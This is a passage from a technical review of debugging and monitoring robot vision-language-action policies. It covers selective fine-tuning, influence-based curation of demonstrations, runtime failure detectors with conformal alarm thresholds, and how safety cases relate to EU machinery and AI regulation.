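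The team compared this with standard LoRA on a Franka robot arm, with 40 trials per task:

| Task | π0, standard LoRA | π0, selected heads | π0.5, standard LoRA | π0.5, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place marker in mug | 75% | 80% | 62.5% | 72.5% |
| Press button hard | 45% | 75% | 90% | 85% |
| Pick up cube | 75% | 90% | 70% | 77.5% |
| Place cube in bowl | 60% | 85% | 65% | 80% |
| Push cup to bowl | 10% | 17.5% | 20% | 27.5% |

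Across all five tasks, π0 succeeded in 139 of 200 trials with selected heads and 106 with standard LoRA, a clear improvement. For π0.5 the totals were 137 and 123, a gap of 7 percentage points with a standard error of about 5, so chance could explain it. Selective training also used 96 per cent fewer trainable parameters and took 14 to 21 per cent less time.

It is less clear that the gain comes from identifying the right heads. When Mitra and colleagues trained only the query weights of the selected heads, the model completed the marker task 10 per cent of the time, the same as π0.5 without fine-tuning. Also training the feed-forward layers raised this to 80 per cent. The choice of heads matters, because another selection method, which adds noise to each head and measures the damage, led to only 15 per cent success. But the team never fine-tuned 20 random heads. They tested random heads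 only on classification, where the random heads reached 82.5 per cent accuracy and the best heads 86.75 per cent.

The paper also claims greater robustness. With extra objects on the table, the selectively trained π0.5 placed the marker in 40 per cent of trials and the standard one in 30 per cent. Both rates were 32.5 percentage points lower than in the normal scene, so the advantage came from the selectively trained model's higher success rate in that scene. More data would not have closed the gap on this task, because success levelled off at about 20 demonstrations for both methods.

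### Tracing failures to demonstrations

Even a well-chosen set of parameters will learn a fault if the demonstrations teach it. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *CUPID*, estimate how each demonstration affects the policy's success rate. They start from influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training example counted slightly more. The influence of a training pair $(s,a)$ on an action $a'$ that the policy took in state $s'$ is

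$$\Psi_a=-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')^\top\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta\,\ell(s,a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the training loss, and $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives over the whole dataset. A positive value means that more weight on the training pair would make the policy's action more likely. To score a whole demonstration $\xi$, the method adds up these influences over $m$ rollouts:

$$\Psi(\xi)=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\frac{R(\tau_i)}{T}\sum_{(s',a')\in\tau_i}\;\sum_{(s,a)\in\xi}\Psi_a$$

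$R(\tau_i)$ is 1 if rollout $\tau_i$ succeeded and −1 if it failed, and $T$ is the length of a rollout. Suppose a demonstration's summed influence divided by $T$ is 0.2 on a successful rollout and 0.6 on a failed one. Its score is $(0.2-0.6)/2=-0.2$, so it mainly encouraged the actions that led to failure, and the engineer should consider removing it.

In one robot test, two-thirds of the demonstrations slid a bin under a receptacle, while the rest picked it up and repositioned it first. The team then shifted the weight inside the bin so that sliding no longer worked reliably. The original policy slid the bin in every trial and failed each time. After CUPID rebalanced the data, a retrained policy succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials. In another test, a policy had learned to associate a white background with pulling a book out horizontally, even when a second book lay on top. Removing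 half of the demonstrations raised its success rate from 44 to 84 per cent. The team ran only 25 trials per policy, but gains of this size are unlikely to be due to chance.

A method that selected demonstrations by their apparent quality did poorly on both tasks because it favoured the more uniform movements, which were the wrong ones. In simulation, CUPID's selections generally produced better policies than random selections of the same size. But on one simulated task, removing almost any demonstration made the policy worse, so curation isn't always worthwhile.

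CUPID uses gradients and doesn't identify features, so an engineer still has to watch the demonstrations to see what they have in common. If the failures make the cause obvious, the engineer can remove the sliding demonstrations by hand. A comparison method with access to labels for this behavior did about as well as CUPID in the bin test. Computing the scores takes roughly as much compute as training the policy, but the curated data can be used to train more than one model. Data that the team selected using small policies also improved a fine-tuned π0.

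### Selecting training moments with a feature

An influence score covers a whole demonstration, but a behaviour may last only a second. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* used an internal feature to find one such brief behaviour, recovery from a failed grasp. The feature, a block in the ninth layer of π0.5, was active in 56 of 81 labelled moments of recovery and in none of 25 successful grasps. The team searched the DROID recordings for this feature and found recoveries in 4,866 of 74,604 episodes.

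They then trained π0.5 again from its base version, but ignored the loss on any action chunk that overlapped a recovery. This removed 1.38 per cent of the training signal. To measure the effect, they closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the policy took to reopen it. They also selected nearly equal amounts of data in four other ways:

| How the team chose the moments to ignore | Time to reopen | Success in normal trials |
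|---|---|---|
| None ignored | 3.13 s | 90% |
| At random | 4.34 s | 100% |
| Nearest neighbours of labelled recoveries | 3.45 s | 100% |
| Direction separating recoveries from other moments | 5.01 s | 65% |
| Influence on recovery actions | 5.74 s | 100% |
| Feature block | 12.93 s | 100% |

The times are averages of 15 trials. The paper's text instead gives a rise from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials, so the slowdown was either fourfold or sevenfold. The feature had the largest effect in both versions. But the team trained each policy only once, so some of the difference between methods could come from variation between training runs.

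This beats several reasonable baselines, but the comparison leaves out a simpler one. An engineer could often find the moments when a grasp failed from the gripper's log, without looking inside the network, because the fingers close further than they would around an object and then open again. The experiment also removed a useful behaviour. The method has not yet been tested for removing a harmful behaviour, or for strengthening recovery by giving those moments more weight.

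### From symptom to remedy

1. **Rule out causes outside the policy.** Check the cameras, their calibration and the motor controller, then repeat the failure with the same starting noise.
2. **If a limit on height, speed or position would prevent the harm, clip the action.** The limit will still apply after someone replaces the model.
3. **If the policy chooses the wrong object or grasp, reword the instruction and run at least 50 trials.** Prompting raised handle grasps from 14 to 46 per cent, which may be enough for a harmless fault.
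4. **If the policy does the right thing in some rollouts, label them and fit an observer.** Steering can then serve as a temporary fix while better training data are on the way. Fine-tune a copy on demonstrations of the right behaviour and compare the two.
5. **If the policy never does the right thing, look for it in the demonstrations.** If it is there but rare, as in the bin test, rebalance the data by hand or with influence scores. If it is absent, collect new demonstrations.
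6. **When retraining, start with standard LoRA.** Try selected heads if demonstrations are scarce, and include a run with the same number of random heads.
7. **Keep weight editing for research.** An engineer who edits a deployed policy should first show that the fault doesn't return through another feature.

### Regression tests after the change

The first test is to repeat the original failure, alternating between the old and new policies from the same starting positions. A few dozen trials are enough to show a jump in success rate from 14 to 74 per cent, but reliably detecting a rise from 70 to 80 per cent takes about 290 trials per policy. A test of steering should also compare the steering vector with a random vector of the same size. The engineer should record how often the controller acts, because intervening in nearly every frame is no longer a small correction.

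The next tests should cover tasks that the engineer didn't mean to change, with objects moved and instructions reworded. They should also include deliberate disturbances, such as a failed grasp, a nudged object or a blocked path, because normal success rates can miss faults. The policy trained without recoveries completed all 20 of its normal trials, and its slow response appeared only when someone closed the gripper by hand.

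After any change to the weights, the engineer also has to recheck the tools that read the network, because an observer or a named feature from the old model may no longer represent the same thing in the new one. Research on steering with vocabulary neurons showed that a neuron's meaning could shift between models and tasks. A steering controller kept after retraining needs a newly fitted observer and new rollouts.

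## Detecting failure while the robot runs

Even a repaired policy will sometimes fail, so a robot also needs a monitor that detects trouble during a rollout. The monitor scores each moment and raises an alarm when the score is too high, so the robot can stop or a person can take over. Warning signs can come from the network's activations or from the commanded movements, which can be read without access to the network.

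### From recorded rollouts to an alarm

*SAFE* (2025) describes a typical procedure. Engineers run the policy on several tasks and label each rollout as a success or a failure, without marking when it went wrong. For the real-robot test, the team recorded 30 successes and 30 failures on each of 13 tasks. They save the activation $e_t$ from the policy's last layer at every step and train a small network $g$ on it. The simpler of two versions keeps a running total:

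$$s_t=\sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big)$$

As in a linear probe, $\sigma$ keeps each step's result between 0 and 1. Training raises the total for failed rollouts and lowers it for successful ones. The other version uses an LSTM, a network that carries a memory from one step to the next. (The printed loss for the LSTM lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as written would teach the network the wrong answers.)

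The usual measure of such a score is AUROC, the chance that a random failure scores higher than a random success, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across four combinations of policy and benchmark, the running total averaged 0.81 on the tasks used for training and 0.78 on new ones. A much simpler method, which compares the current activation with stored ones from successes and failures, reached 0.74 on new tasks. In two of the four combinations, the best method on new tasks measured how much ten sampled actions varied or disagreed with earlier plans, without using activations. Sampling ten actions made π0 about 1.5 times slower and π0-FAST 2.2 times slower, while *SAFE* added less than a millisecond.

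Rollout length can inflate these scores. A failed rollout usually runs until the time limit, while a successful one may end early, so a running total can grow larger in failures even if nothing in the individual steps indicates failure. A monitor should therefore outperform a rule that uses only elapsed time. Ahmed and colleagues compared their MIND monitor with a rule that raises an alarm once an attempt outlasts 95 per cent of successful ones. The rule typically reacted 49 to 158 steps after the failure began, while MIND reacted after 10 to 28 steps.

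### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration sets the alarm threshold using successful rollouts that the monitor did not train on. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ActProbe*, use a simple version. They take the highest score from each of $n$ successful rollouts, sort these scores from low to high, and set the threshold at the score in position

$$k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-alarm rate that the engineer will accept. With 50 rollouts and $\alpha=0.1$, $k$ is 46. If a new successful rollout comes from the same conditions, it is equally likely to take any of the 51 places in the combined ranking. It causes a false alarm only if it takes one of the top five, which has a probability of 5/51, or 9.8 per cent. This reasoning works for any score, however the scores are distributed.

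*SAFE* uses a threshold that changes over time, which suits a cumulative score that rises even in successful rollouts. At each step, the threshold is the average score of successful rollouts plus a margin. *SAFE* chooses the margins so that, with probability $1-\alpha$, the score of a new successful rollout stays below the threshold at every step.

The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that output random numbers would satisfy it too, while missing most failures. The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 50 rollouts and a target of 10 per cent, the actual false-alarm rate varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 4 percentage points. Small calibration sets can't support strict targets. With eight successful rollouts, the lowest false-alarm rate the method can guarantee is one in nine.

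The guarantee also holds only if the new rollouts come from the same conditions as the calibration rollouts. Suppose the scores of successful rollouts follow a normal distribution and the threshold gives 10 per cent false alarms. If moving the camera raises every score by one standard deviation, the false-alarm rate becomes 39 per cent. If the scores fall instead, the robot raises fewer alarms and misses more failures, which is harder to notice than extra false alarms.

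*SAFE* calibrates on successes from familiar tasks and then tests on new tasks, so the guarantee doesn't apply to its main experiment. An engineer should recalibrate after changing the task, the camera or the policy's weights. A jump in alarms without a matching drop in the success rate suggests the threshold is out of date.

### How many alarms are right

A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent doesn't mean that 90 per cent of alarms are right. That share also depends on how often the robot fails:

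$$\text{share of alarms that are right}=\frac{r\,d}{r\,d+(1-r)\,f}$$

Here $r$ is the failure rate, $d$ the share of failures that the monitor detects, and $f$ the share of successes that trigger a false alarm. Suppose a robot fails in 5 per cent of 1,000 rollouts, and its monitor detects 90 per cent of failures but also raises an alarm in 10 per cent of successes. The monitor raises 45 true alarms from the 50 failures and 95 false ones from the 950 successes, so about a third of the 140 alarms are correct. If the robot's failure rate falls to 1 per cent, the same monitor raises 9 true alarms and 99 false ones.

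Published tests can hide this problem because they contain many failures. For half the alarms in the first example to be right, the engineer would have to reduce the false alarm rate to about 4.7 per cent. Whether that is necessary depends on how harmful the failures are compared with needless stops. A person may accept two needless stops to prevent one dropped pan of hot oil, but probably not to prevent one misplaced sponge.

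### Detection without failed examples

Recording failures can be expensive or dangerous, and a new failure may not resemble the recorded ones. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for failure data by combining two scores.

The first measures how unusual the policy's last-layer activations are compared with those from its fine-tuning data. For each action position $p$, it computes a squared Mahalanobis distance and keeps the largest:

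$$s_{\text{feature}}=\max_p\;(h_p-\mu_p)^\top\,\Sigma_p^{-1}\,(h_p-\mu_p)$$

Here $h_p$ is the current activation, $\mu_p$ is the average activation in the fine-tuning data, and $\Sigma_p$ describes how the activations normally vary. If the activation were a single number with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, a reading of 7 would be four standard deviations from the average and would score $4^2 = 16$. For π0.5, the method computes all these activations from one fixed noise sample.

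The second score measures how much the policy departs from its earlier plans. A policy usually executes only the first part of an action chunk before producing a new one, so the two chunks overlap. The method averages the disagreement over the overlap and divides it by the distance the new plan covers there. Suppose the old plan puts the gripper at 10, 12 and 14 centimetres and the new one puts it at 10, 9 and 8. The average disagreement is 3 centimetres and the new plan covers 2, so the score is 1.5. The same disagreement during a 20-centimetre movement would give a score of 0.15. The method smooths this score with a moving average because a policy can change its plan once and still succeed.

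The alarm sounds when either score passes its threshold. This adds 1 to 3 milliseconds to each action chunk.

Seligmann and colleagues report that only the combination of the consistency score and feature distance works reliably across tasks, but in their results the consistency score alone was generally more accurate. They measure accuracy by the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends on the failure rate, so the results can't be compared directly with AUROC. For π0.5 on six real tasks, the average was 0.83 for consistency, 0.72 for feature distance and 0.77 for the combination. On LIBERO-Plus, the averages were 0.75, 0.64 and 0.72. With X-VLA, consistency was again at least as accurate as the combination on average.

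Activations help more with detecting failures quickly, at least on X-VLA. On LIBERO-Plus, adding them to consistency lowered a measure that penalises late and missed detections from 0.27 to 0.18, where lower is better. For π0.5 the measure barely changed, at 0.46 and 0.47. Feature distance also tends to do better than consistency when a robot smoothly repeats the same failed movement, because the robot's plans then agree. But feature distance's results can depend heavily on the fixed noise. On a kitchen task with π0.5, the confidence interval for its accuracy ran from 0.41 to 0.82, so an engineer should test several noise samples.

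Both scores can miss a policy that confidently stops or carries out the wrong instruction. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, adds a second monitor that catches some of these failures by using a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing.

### A score that splits into named concepts

The monitors above raise an alarm without explaining it. MIND uses only sparse autoencoder features that have passed its naming test. For each feature, it records whether the feature is on now, how often it has been on over the last 4, 16 and 64 frames, and how often it has switched on or off over the last 16. These numbers form a vector $z_t$, and the score is a weighted sum of them, $s_t=w^\top z_t+w_0$. The difference from the average successful score $\bar s$ therefore splits exactly into separate terms:

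$$s_t-\bar s=\sum_j w_j\,(z_{t,j}-\bar z_j)$$

Here $\bar z_j$ is the average of entry $j$ in successful rollouts. Suppose "gripper closing next" has a weight of 2 and is usually on in 10 per cent of recent frames but is now on in 60 per cent. This adds 1.0 to the score. If "bowl grasped" has a weight of −3 and is usually on in 50 per cent of recent frames but is now never on, it adds 1.5. The monitor would report both concepts as responsible for the alarm.

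Ahmed and colleagues compared this monitor with one trained the same way on all the activations. Each cell gives AUROC, with the false-alarm rate in brackets. LingBot-VLA is another policy with an action expert.

| Policy and task | Named features | All activations |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Spatial | 1.00 (3%) | 1.00 (2%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Object | 0.89 (5%) | 0.91 (7%) |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO-Goal | 0.92 (5%) | 0.92 (7%) |
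| LingBot-VLA, lifting a pot | 0.58 (4%) | 0.60 (4%) |
| LingBot-VLA, pressing a bell | 0.72 (2%) | 0.63 (3%) |
| π0.5, four simulated tasks | 0.991 (3%) | 0.988 (6%) |
| π0.5, real robot, pot and lid | 0.70 (13%) | 0.74 (13%) |
| π0.5, real robot, stacking cups | 0.60 (0%) | 0.61 (13%) |

On π0.5 in simulation, the two AUROC values are effectively tied, but named features gave about half as many false alarms as all activations. The counts were about three and five in 88 successful test rollouts, so chance could easily explain the difference. If the difference is real, it would matter in use. With a failure rate of 5 per cent and the measured detection rates (99 per cent for named features and 95 per cent for all activations), about 63 per cent of alarms would be correct with named features, compared with 45 per cent with all activations.

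The 0.991 comes from a decision-tree monitor, not from the weighted sum, so the exact split into concepts doesn't apply to it. The OpenVLA results in the table support the weighted sum, and they include a task that no part of MIND was trained on.

On the physical robot, the confidence intervals for the named features were 0.44 to 0.95 for the pot task and 0.33 to 0.86 for the cup task, so neither result is clearly better than guessing. Each task had only eight successes, and 11 or 14 failures. Ahmed and colleagues attribute the low scores to the operator, who stopped failing attempts after about two seconds, so the recordings show little of each failure. When they cut the OpenVLA data to the same number of attempts, the median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00. That supports their explanation, although a real robot also differs from a simulator in other ways.

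One variant reached 0.84 on the pot task. It caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm. But it was the best of several variants on these same attempts, so it would probably score lower in a new test.

The explanations are less reliable than the alarms. In one OpenVLA failure, the largest contribution to the alarm, 32 per cent, came from the inactivity of features that are active in every ordinary frame, and an engineer can learn little from that. The decision to close the gripper contributed 30 per cent. A language model turns the record into a short diagnosis, but the type of failure it named matched the simulator's in only 15 of 48 OpenVLA failures. An engineer can use the named concepts to decide what to test first, but shouldn't assume they caused the failure.

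### The case for reading only the actions

Huang and colleagues argue that internal features mix the appearance of the scene with the policy's behaviour, so a detector trained on them learns the training tasks and transfers poorly to others. Their detector, ActProbe, uses two numbers from the policy's output. One is the disagreement between overlapping action chunks, and the other is the overall size of the current chunk:

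$$\text{ACM}_t=\sqrt{\sum_{i=0}^{H-1}\lVert a_{t+i\mid t}\rVert^2}$$

Here $a_{t+i\mid t}$ is the action planned at time $t$ for $i$ steps later, and $H$ is the chunk length. Large values can indicate an oversized correction. A small recurrent network turns the two numbers into a probability of failure.

The team trained it and SAFE on the same rollouts, 50 per task, and measured AUROC from the first quarter of each rollout. The table also includes STAC-Single, a score for disagreement between chunks that needs no training. RoboCasa is a simulated benchmark of household tasks. Each cell gives the result on familiar tasks, then on new ones:

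| Policy and benchmark | SAFE (running total) | STAC-Single | ActProbe |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, LIBERO | 0.77 → 0.59 | 0.65 → 0.65 | 0.80 → 0.71 |
| OpenVLA, LIBERO | 0.81 → 0.68 | not applicable | 0.76 → 0.74 |
| GR00T, RoboCasa | 0.74 → 0.62 | 0.74 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.76 |
| π0.5, RoboCasa | 0.74 → 0.71 | 0.62 → 0.66 | 0.70 → 0.74 |

On familiar tasks, SAFE and ActProbe score about the same on average. On new tasks, SAFE's average drops to 0.65, while ActProbe's drops only to 0.74. This is good evidence that SAFE's early warnings transfer poorly. Over whole rollouts, however, *SAFE* reports that its running total scores 0.73 for π0 on new LIBERO tasks, compared with 0.69 for STAC-Single. Activations may therefore transfer better once a failure is under way.

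ActProbe also receives the elapsed time and an encoding of the instruction, in addition to actions. Without the instruction, ActProbe on GR00T beat SAFE in three of five task categories, one by only 0.002, and clearly lost in the other two. Elapsed time could also give it an unfair advantage. If the first quarter means a quarter of each rollout's length, it lasts longer in a long failed rollout than in a short successful one. SAFE's running total would benefit in the same way, but STAC-Single would not.

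The real-robot test gives little support to either side. Huang and colleagues tested simulation-trained detectors on a humanoid robot with two new tasks. ActProbe judged 11 of 24 rollouts correctly, SAFE 5 and STAC-Single 1. Each rollout either succeeds or fails, so the better of two fixed strategies, always raising an alarm or never raising one, would have been right at least 12 times.

The practical case for an action-only monitor is stronger. It works on a policy whose weights are secret, and Seligmann and colleagues also found plan consistency more accurate than feature distance. An engineer should start with such a monitor and add activations only if doing so catches more failures, or catches them sooner, at the same false-alarm rate. Nobody has yet compared ActProbe with MIND.

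### Warning in time

An alarm just before the end of a failed rollout may be too late to help. In *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?*, Rogers, Lin and Brown (2026) measured warning time relative to the point of no return. They ran OpenVLA on the ten long LIBERO tasks, where it succeeded 51.6 per cent of the time. For each failed test rollout, they restored the simulator to several earlier moments and had the policy retry four times from each. The point of no return is the earliest tested moment from which every retry failed, provided that every retry from later tested moments failed too.

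Their monitor is a linear classifier on sparse autoencoder features averaged over 40 steps. The last two columns below apply its results to 1,000 rollouts with 50 failures, counting an alarm as useful only if it came before the point of no return:

| Alarm threshold | Successes with a false alarm | Failures caught in time | Median warning | Useful alarms per 1,000 | False alarms per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
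| 0.5 | 64% | 88% | 190 steps | 44 | 608 |
| 0.7 | 25% | 55% | 160 steps | about 28 | about 238 |
| 0.9 | 14% | 33% | 70 steps | about 17 | 133 |

OpenVLA runs at about six steps a second, so 70 steps would give a person about 12 seconds to react. But even the strictest threshold would produce eight false alarms for each useful one.

The point of no return is only an estimate. Four attempts can easily all fail by chance when the true success rate is 25 per cent, although requiring all later attempts to fail too reduces this risk. The estimate also applies only to this policy, and a person might still rescue a rollout that the policy can't.

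### Alarms before anything has gone wrong

A very early alarm could mean that the monitor has detected a developing mistake, or only that it has recognised a difficult task. OpenVLA's success rate in this experiment ranged from 12 per cent on the task with two moka pots to 80 per cent on the one with a book. A monitor that only identified the task and output that task's failure rate would have an AUROC of 0.70 over the 500 rollouts. Rogers and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.68 for the first 80 steps and 0.71 before the point of no return.

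The two calculations use different sets of rollouts, but the figures are close enough to cast doubt on the early warnings. The monitor uses the average over image positions at layer 0, near the image encoder, where the objects in view could easily reveal the task. The paper's baseline predicts the more common outcome at each step without taking the task into account. Calculating AUROC separately within each task would show whether the monitor does more than recognize the task. ActProbe needs the same check on familiar tasks, because its copy of the instruction identifies the task.

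Some features do respond to visible trouble. Of the 30 rollouts in which feature 480 was most active, 29 failed, and the robot was often standing almost still next to the object it should have picked up. A record of the arm's movements would probably also show when the robot stalls.

Ahmed and colleagues treat alarms raised before a failure begins as a sign that the monitor may be unreliable. On two OpenVLA suites, a monitor that used all activations raised 29 to 38 per cent of its alarms before the failure began, compared with 7 to 21 per cent across three suites for a variant that used named features. They take this as evidence that named features respond to the failure itself. But they define the start of a failure partly by a deadline, the time by which 90 per cent of successful rollouts had reached the next stage. A policy can make its mistake well before that, so some of the early alarms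 may be correct.

Restoring the simulator to its state at the moment of the alarm and rerunning the policy several times would help separate these cases. If the policy nearly always succeeds from there, the alarm was premature. If it succeeds less often than it does from the same stage of other rollouts of that task, the monitor has detected something specific to this attempt.

### Stopping or handing over

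A robot can respond to an alarm by holding its arm still, but that isn't always safe, for example when the gripper is holding a pan over a flame. Engineers should therefore choose a response for each stage of the task and count how many failures it prevents and how many otherwise successful runs it spoils. Ahmed and colleagues offer no recovery method, and Seligmann and colleagues leave takeover by a human operator to future work.

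Huang and colleagues did act on their alarms during training in simulation, ending rollouts that ActProbe flagged as likely to fail and starting new ones. This let a GR00T policy reach the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer simulated steps. A false alarm in training wastes only part of a rollout, but on a working robot it interrupts a task that would have succeeded. A threshold that works in training may therefore be far too low for a working robot.

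## What internal evidence adds to a safety case

Before a robot works next to people, someone has to decide that it is safe enough, usually based on a safety case. This is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The claim could turn out to be false, such as "the arm will not hit anyone in packing cell 4". The evidence consists of test records, calculations and inspections. The argument explains why the evidence supports the claim, and it is often the weakest part. For example, 3,000 trials without a collision support the claim about cell 4 only if the trials resembled the work there and nobody has changed the software since.

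Safety engineers call a specific reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. For example, if every trial took place under full lighting but the night shift dims the lights, the engineer has to run new trials or limit the claim to the day shift.

### How far testing goes

Suppose a robot fails with probability $p$ on each trial, independently of the others. The probability of $n$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 per cent confidence, solves

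$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad\text{so}\qquad p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

With 3,000 trials, the limit is 0.1 per cent. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and acts as intended 99 per cent of the time would make 100 mistakes a day. At the limit of 0.1 per cent, it could still make ten.

Stricter targets soon become impractical to test. Showing that a robot fails less than once in a million trials takes three million trials without a failure, or 5.7 years of continuous testing at one minute per trial. One failure in 3,000 trials raises the upper limit on the failure rate to 0.16 per cent. Strictly speaking, the count also restarts whenever engineers retrain the policy, because the old trials tested a different policy.

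The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the 3,000 trials used 30 table layouts, 100 times each, and the policy either always succeeds or always fails on a given layout. The engineer has then tested only 30 independent cases, and up to 9.5 per cent of all layouts could still cause failures.

A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to the conditions tested. Suppose everyone who approached the arm during the trials wore a high-visibility vest. A policy that detects people and a policy that detects vests would both pass. If 2 per cent of encounters in the real warehouse involve a visitor without a vest, the policy that detects vests could fail in all of them, a failure rate twenty times the calculated limit. Another 3,000 trials with vests wouldn't reveal this.

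Internal evidence from an intervention could show that the policy's response to people depends on the colour of their vests. The engineer would then know to repeat the trials without vests to find out how serious the problem is.

### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The EU's Machinery Regulation covers warehouse robot arms. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to *Regulation 2023/1230/EU*, a summary by the EU's workplace safety agency, EU-OSHA. The regulation, which the Council of the European Union and the European Parliament signed in 2023, requires manufacturers to first remove hazards through the design, then add protection against the remaining risks, and only then inform users about any risks that are left.

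Some rules apply only to machines that have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operate with varying levels of autonomy:

- The control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space.
- Software-based safety systems must record data on their safety-related decisions. Someone must keep these data for a year, so that a national authority can check whether the machine complies.
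- It must be possible to correct the machine at all times.
- Where relevant, the machine must communicate its planned actions to operators, such as what it is going to do and why.

The last rule is the closest the regulation comes to requiring an explanation. It appears under ergonomics, next to rules about operators' fatigue and stress. The message must be comprehensible, but the reason it gives doesn't have to be the actual cause of the movement. A robot could therefore comply with the rule as written by producing text like AutoVLA's, which usually matched the planned trajectory but had little influence on it.

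The recording rule doesn't specify which data to record. Storing raw activations would take a lot of space. One layer of π0.5 produced about 3.5 terabytes over 2,000 episodes, so an arm that completed 1,000 episodes a day would fill about 640 terabytes a year. Camera images, commands and run-time monitor scores would take far less space. Engineers could later recompute the activations from the images if they had also kept the model's exact weights and noise seeds.

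It is unclear which robots these rules cover. A policy whose weights are fixed after training does not evolve in the ordinary sense. Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that such a policy still counts as self-evolving, because the unpredictability that concerns regulators arises during training and shows up in operation. This is one company's interpretation, but it matters because, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*, manufacturers need a third-party assessment for safety components that have self-evolving behaviour and use machine learning to ensure a safety function.

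Intertek reads the regulation as requiring this assessment for a frozen network that detects people and stops the arm. A network that only picks boxes while a conventional laser scanner protects people performs no safety function, so it wouldn't need the assessment for this reason. The regulation therefore gives manufacturers an incentive to keep learned networks out of safety functions.

### What changed in the AI Act in 2026

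The EU AI Act sets requirements for high-risk AI systems in many sectors. Companies that use such a system must be able to interpret its output, and the people who oversee it must be able to understand its capacities and limitations. The act also requires logs, risk management and suitable accuracy and robustness, but it doesn't require anyone to inspect a network's activations.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products.

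The same regulation moved machinery into a group of products covered by their own sector's law, so most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to a warehouse robot arm. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, including those on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. These additions must apply by 2 August 2028.

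EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes that the practical effect will depend on what the Commission writes. It also reports that no harmonised standards on AI are available yet under the Machinery Regulation. Such standards would give manufacturers a recognised way to comply. Until they are available, manufacturers can rely on the corresponding standards for the AI Act, once those exist. An arm sold in early 2027 must therefore meet the Machinery Regulation's general rules, possibly without an official standard for applying them to a learned policy.

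The 2026 changes also redefined "safety component" to mean an AI system whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A policy that moves boxes doesn't meet the first condition, but it may meet the second. The manufacturer could argue that an independent safety function stops the robot arm before the policy's errors can hurt anyone, but that is a safety argument too and needs evidence.

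### Aviation guidance and voluntary standards

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) treats explanation in more detail in its *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*, which covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them. The guidance distinguishes explanations for developers, certifiers and accident investigators from explanations for pilots and other users during operation. If nobody can explain a network well enough, it requires the applicant to reduce the remaining risk by other means, such as supervising the system's output.

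This guidance is not yet law. EASA published a first proposal for rules based on it on 10 November 2025 (Czech Civil Aviation Authority, *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07*, 2025). Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reports that a second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. Under the 2026 changes, EU lawmakers must take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when they write aviation rules for AI safety components.

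In a 2026 paper for aviation authorities, EASA describes AI assurance as evidence that a system performs its function safely within its declared operating conditions. It also says that a model's behaviour can't be separated from the data and learning process behind it. An assessor would therefore examine a robot policy's training demonstrations as well as the finished network.

Road vehicles have more standards, though companies follow them voluntarily unless a law or contract makes them binding. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken, for example when a camera works but the software doesn't recognise a pedestrian in unusual clothing. Developers who follow it search for the conditions that trigger such behaviour. The vest problem is one of these hazards, so an internal test could help with that search.

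ISO/PAS 8800 extends this work to AI in road vehicles and calls for an assurance argument about the AI system. UL 4600 calls for a safety case for the whole autonomous product, along with independent assessment. Its detailed points range from mandatory to recommended, so although the standard is voluntary, a company must address some of them before claiming to conform.

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, divides the safety argument for a machine-learning component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, model learning, verification and deployment. Evidence from a probe or an intervention would fit best in the verification stage, alongside ordinary tests.

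| Text | Status | What it asks about learned components |
|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation | Binding from 20 January 2027 | Limits on task and movement; records of safety decisions; comprehensible communication with operators |
| AI Act, high-risk rules | Binding from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028; for machinery, only through additions to the Machinery Regulation | Interpretable output, informed human oversight, logs, accuracy and robustness |
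| EASA's November 2025 proposal | Not in force | General specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation |
| EASA's machine-learning guidance | Guidance | Explanations for engineers, investigators and users |
| ISO 21448 | Voluntary standard | A search for conditions that trigger hazards without a fault |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Voluntary specification | An assurance argument for AI in road vehicles |
| UL 4600 | Voluntary standard | A safety case for the whole product |
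| AMLAS | Method | An argument and evidence at each of six stages |

None of these texts requires a manufacturer to use probes, feature dictionaries or activation patching. A manufacturer may submit evidence from these methods, and the assessor then has to decide how much weight to give it.

### Robots that walk or balance

An arm bolted to the floor can usually stop safely when its controller cuts the power and applies the brakes, but a humanoid that loses power falls over, possibly onto the person it should protect. The engineering association IEEE (2025) concludes in a report on humanoids that the current standards framework was not designed for them, because most robot standards assume a fixed or stable machine.

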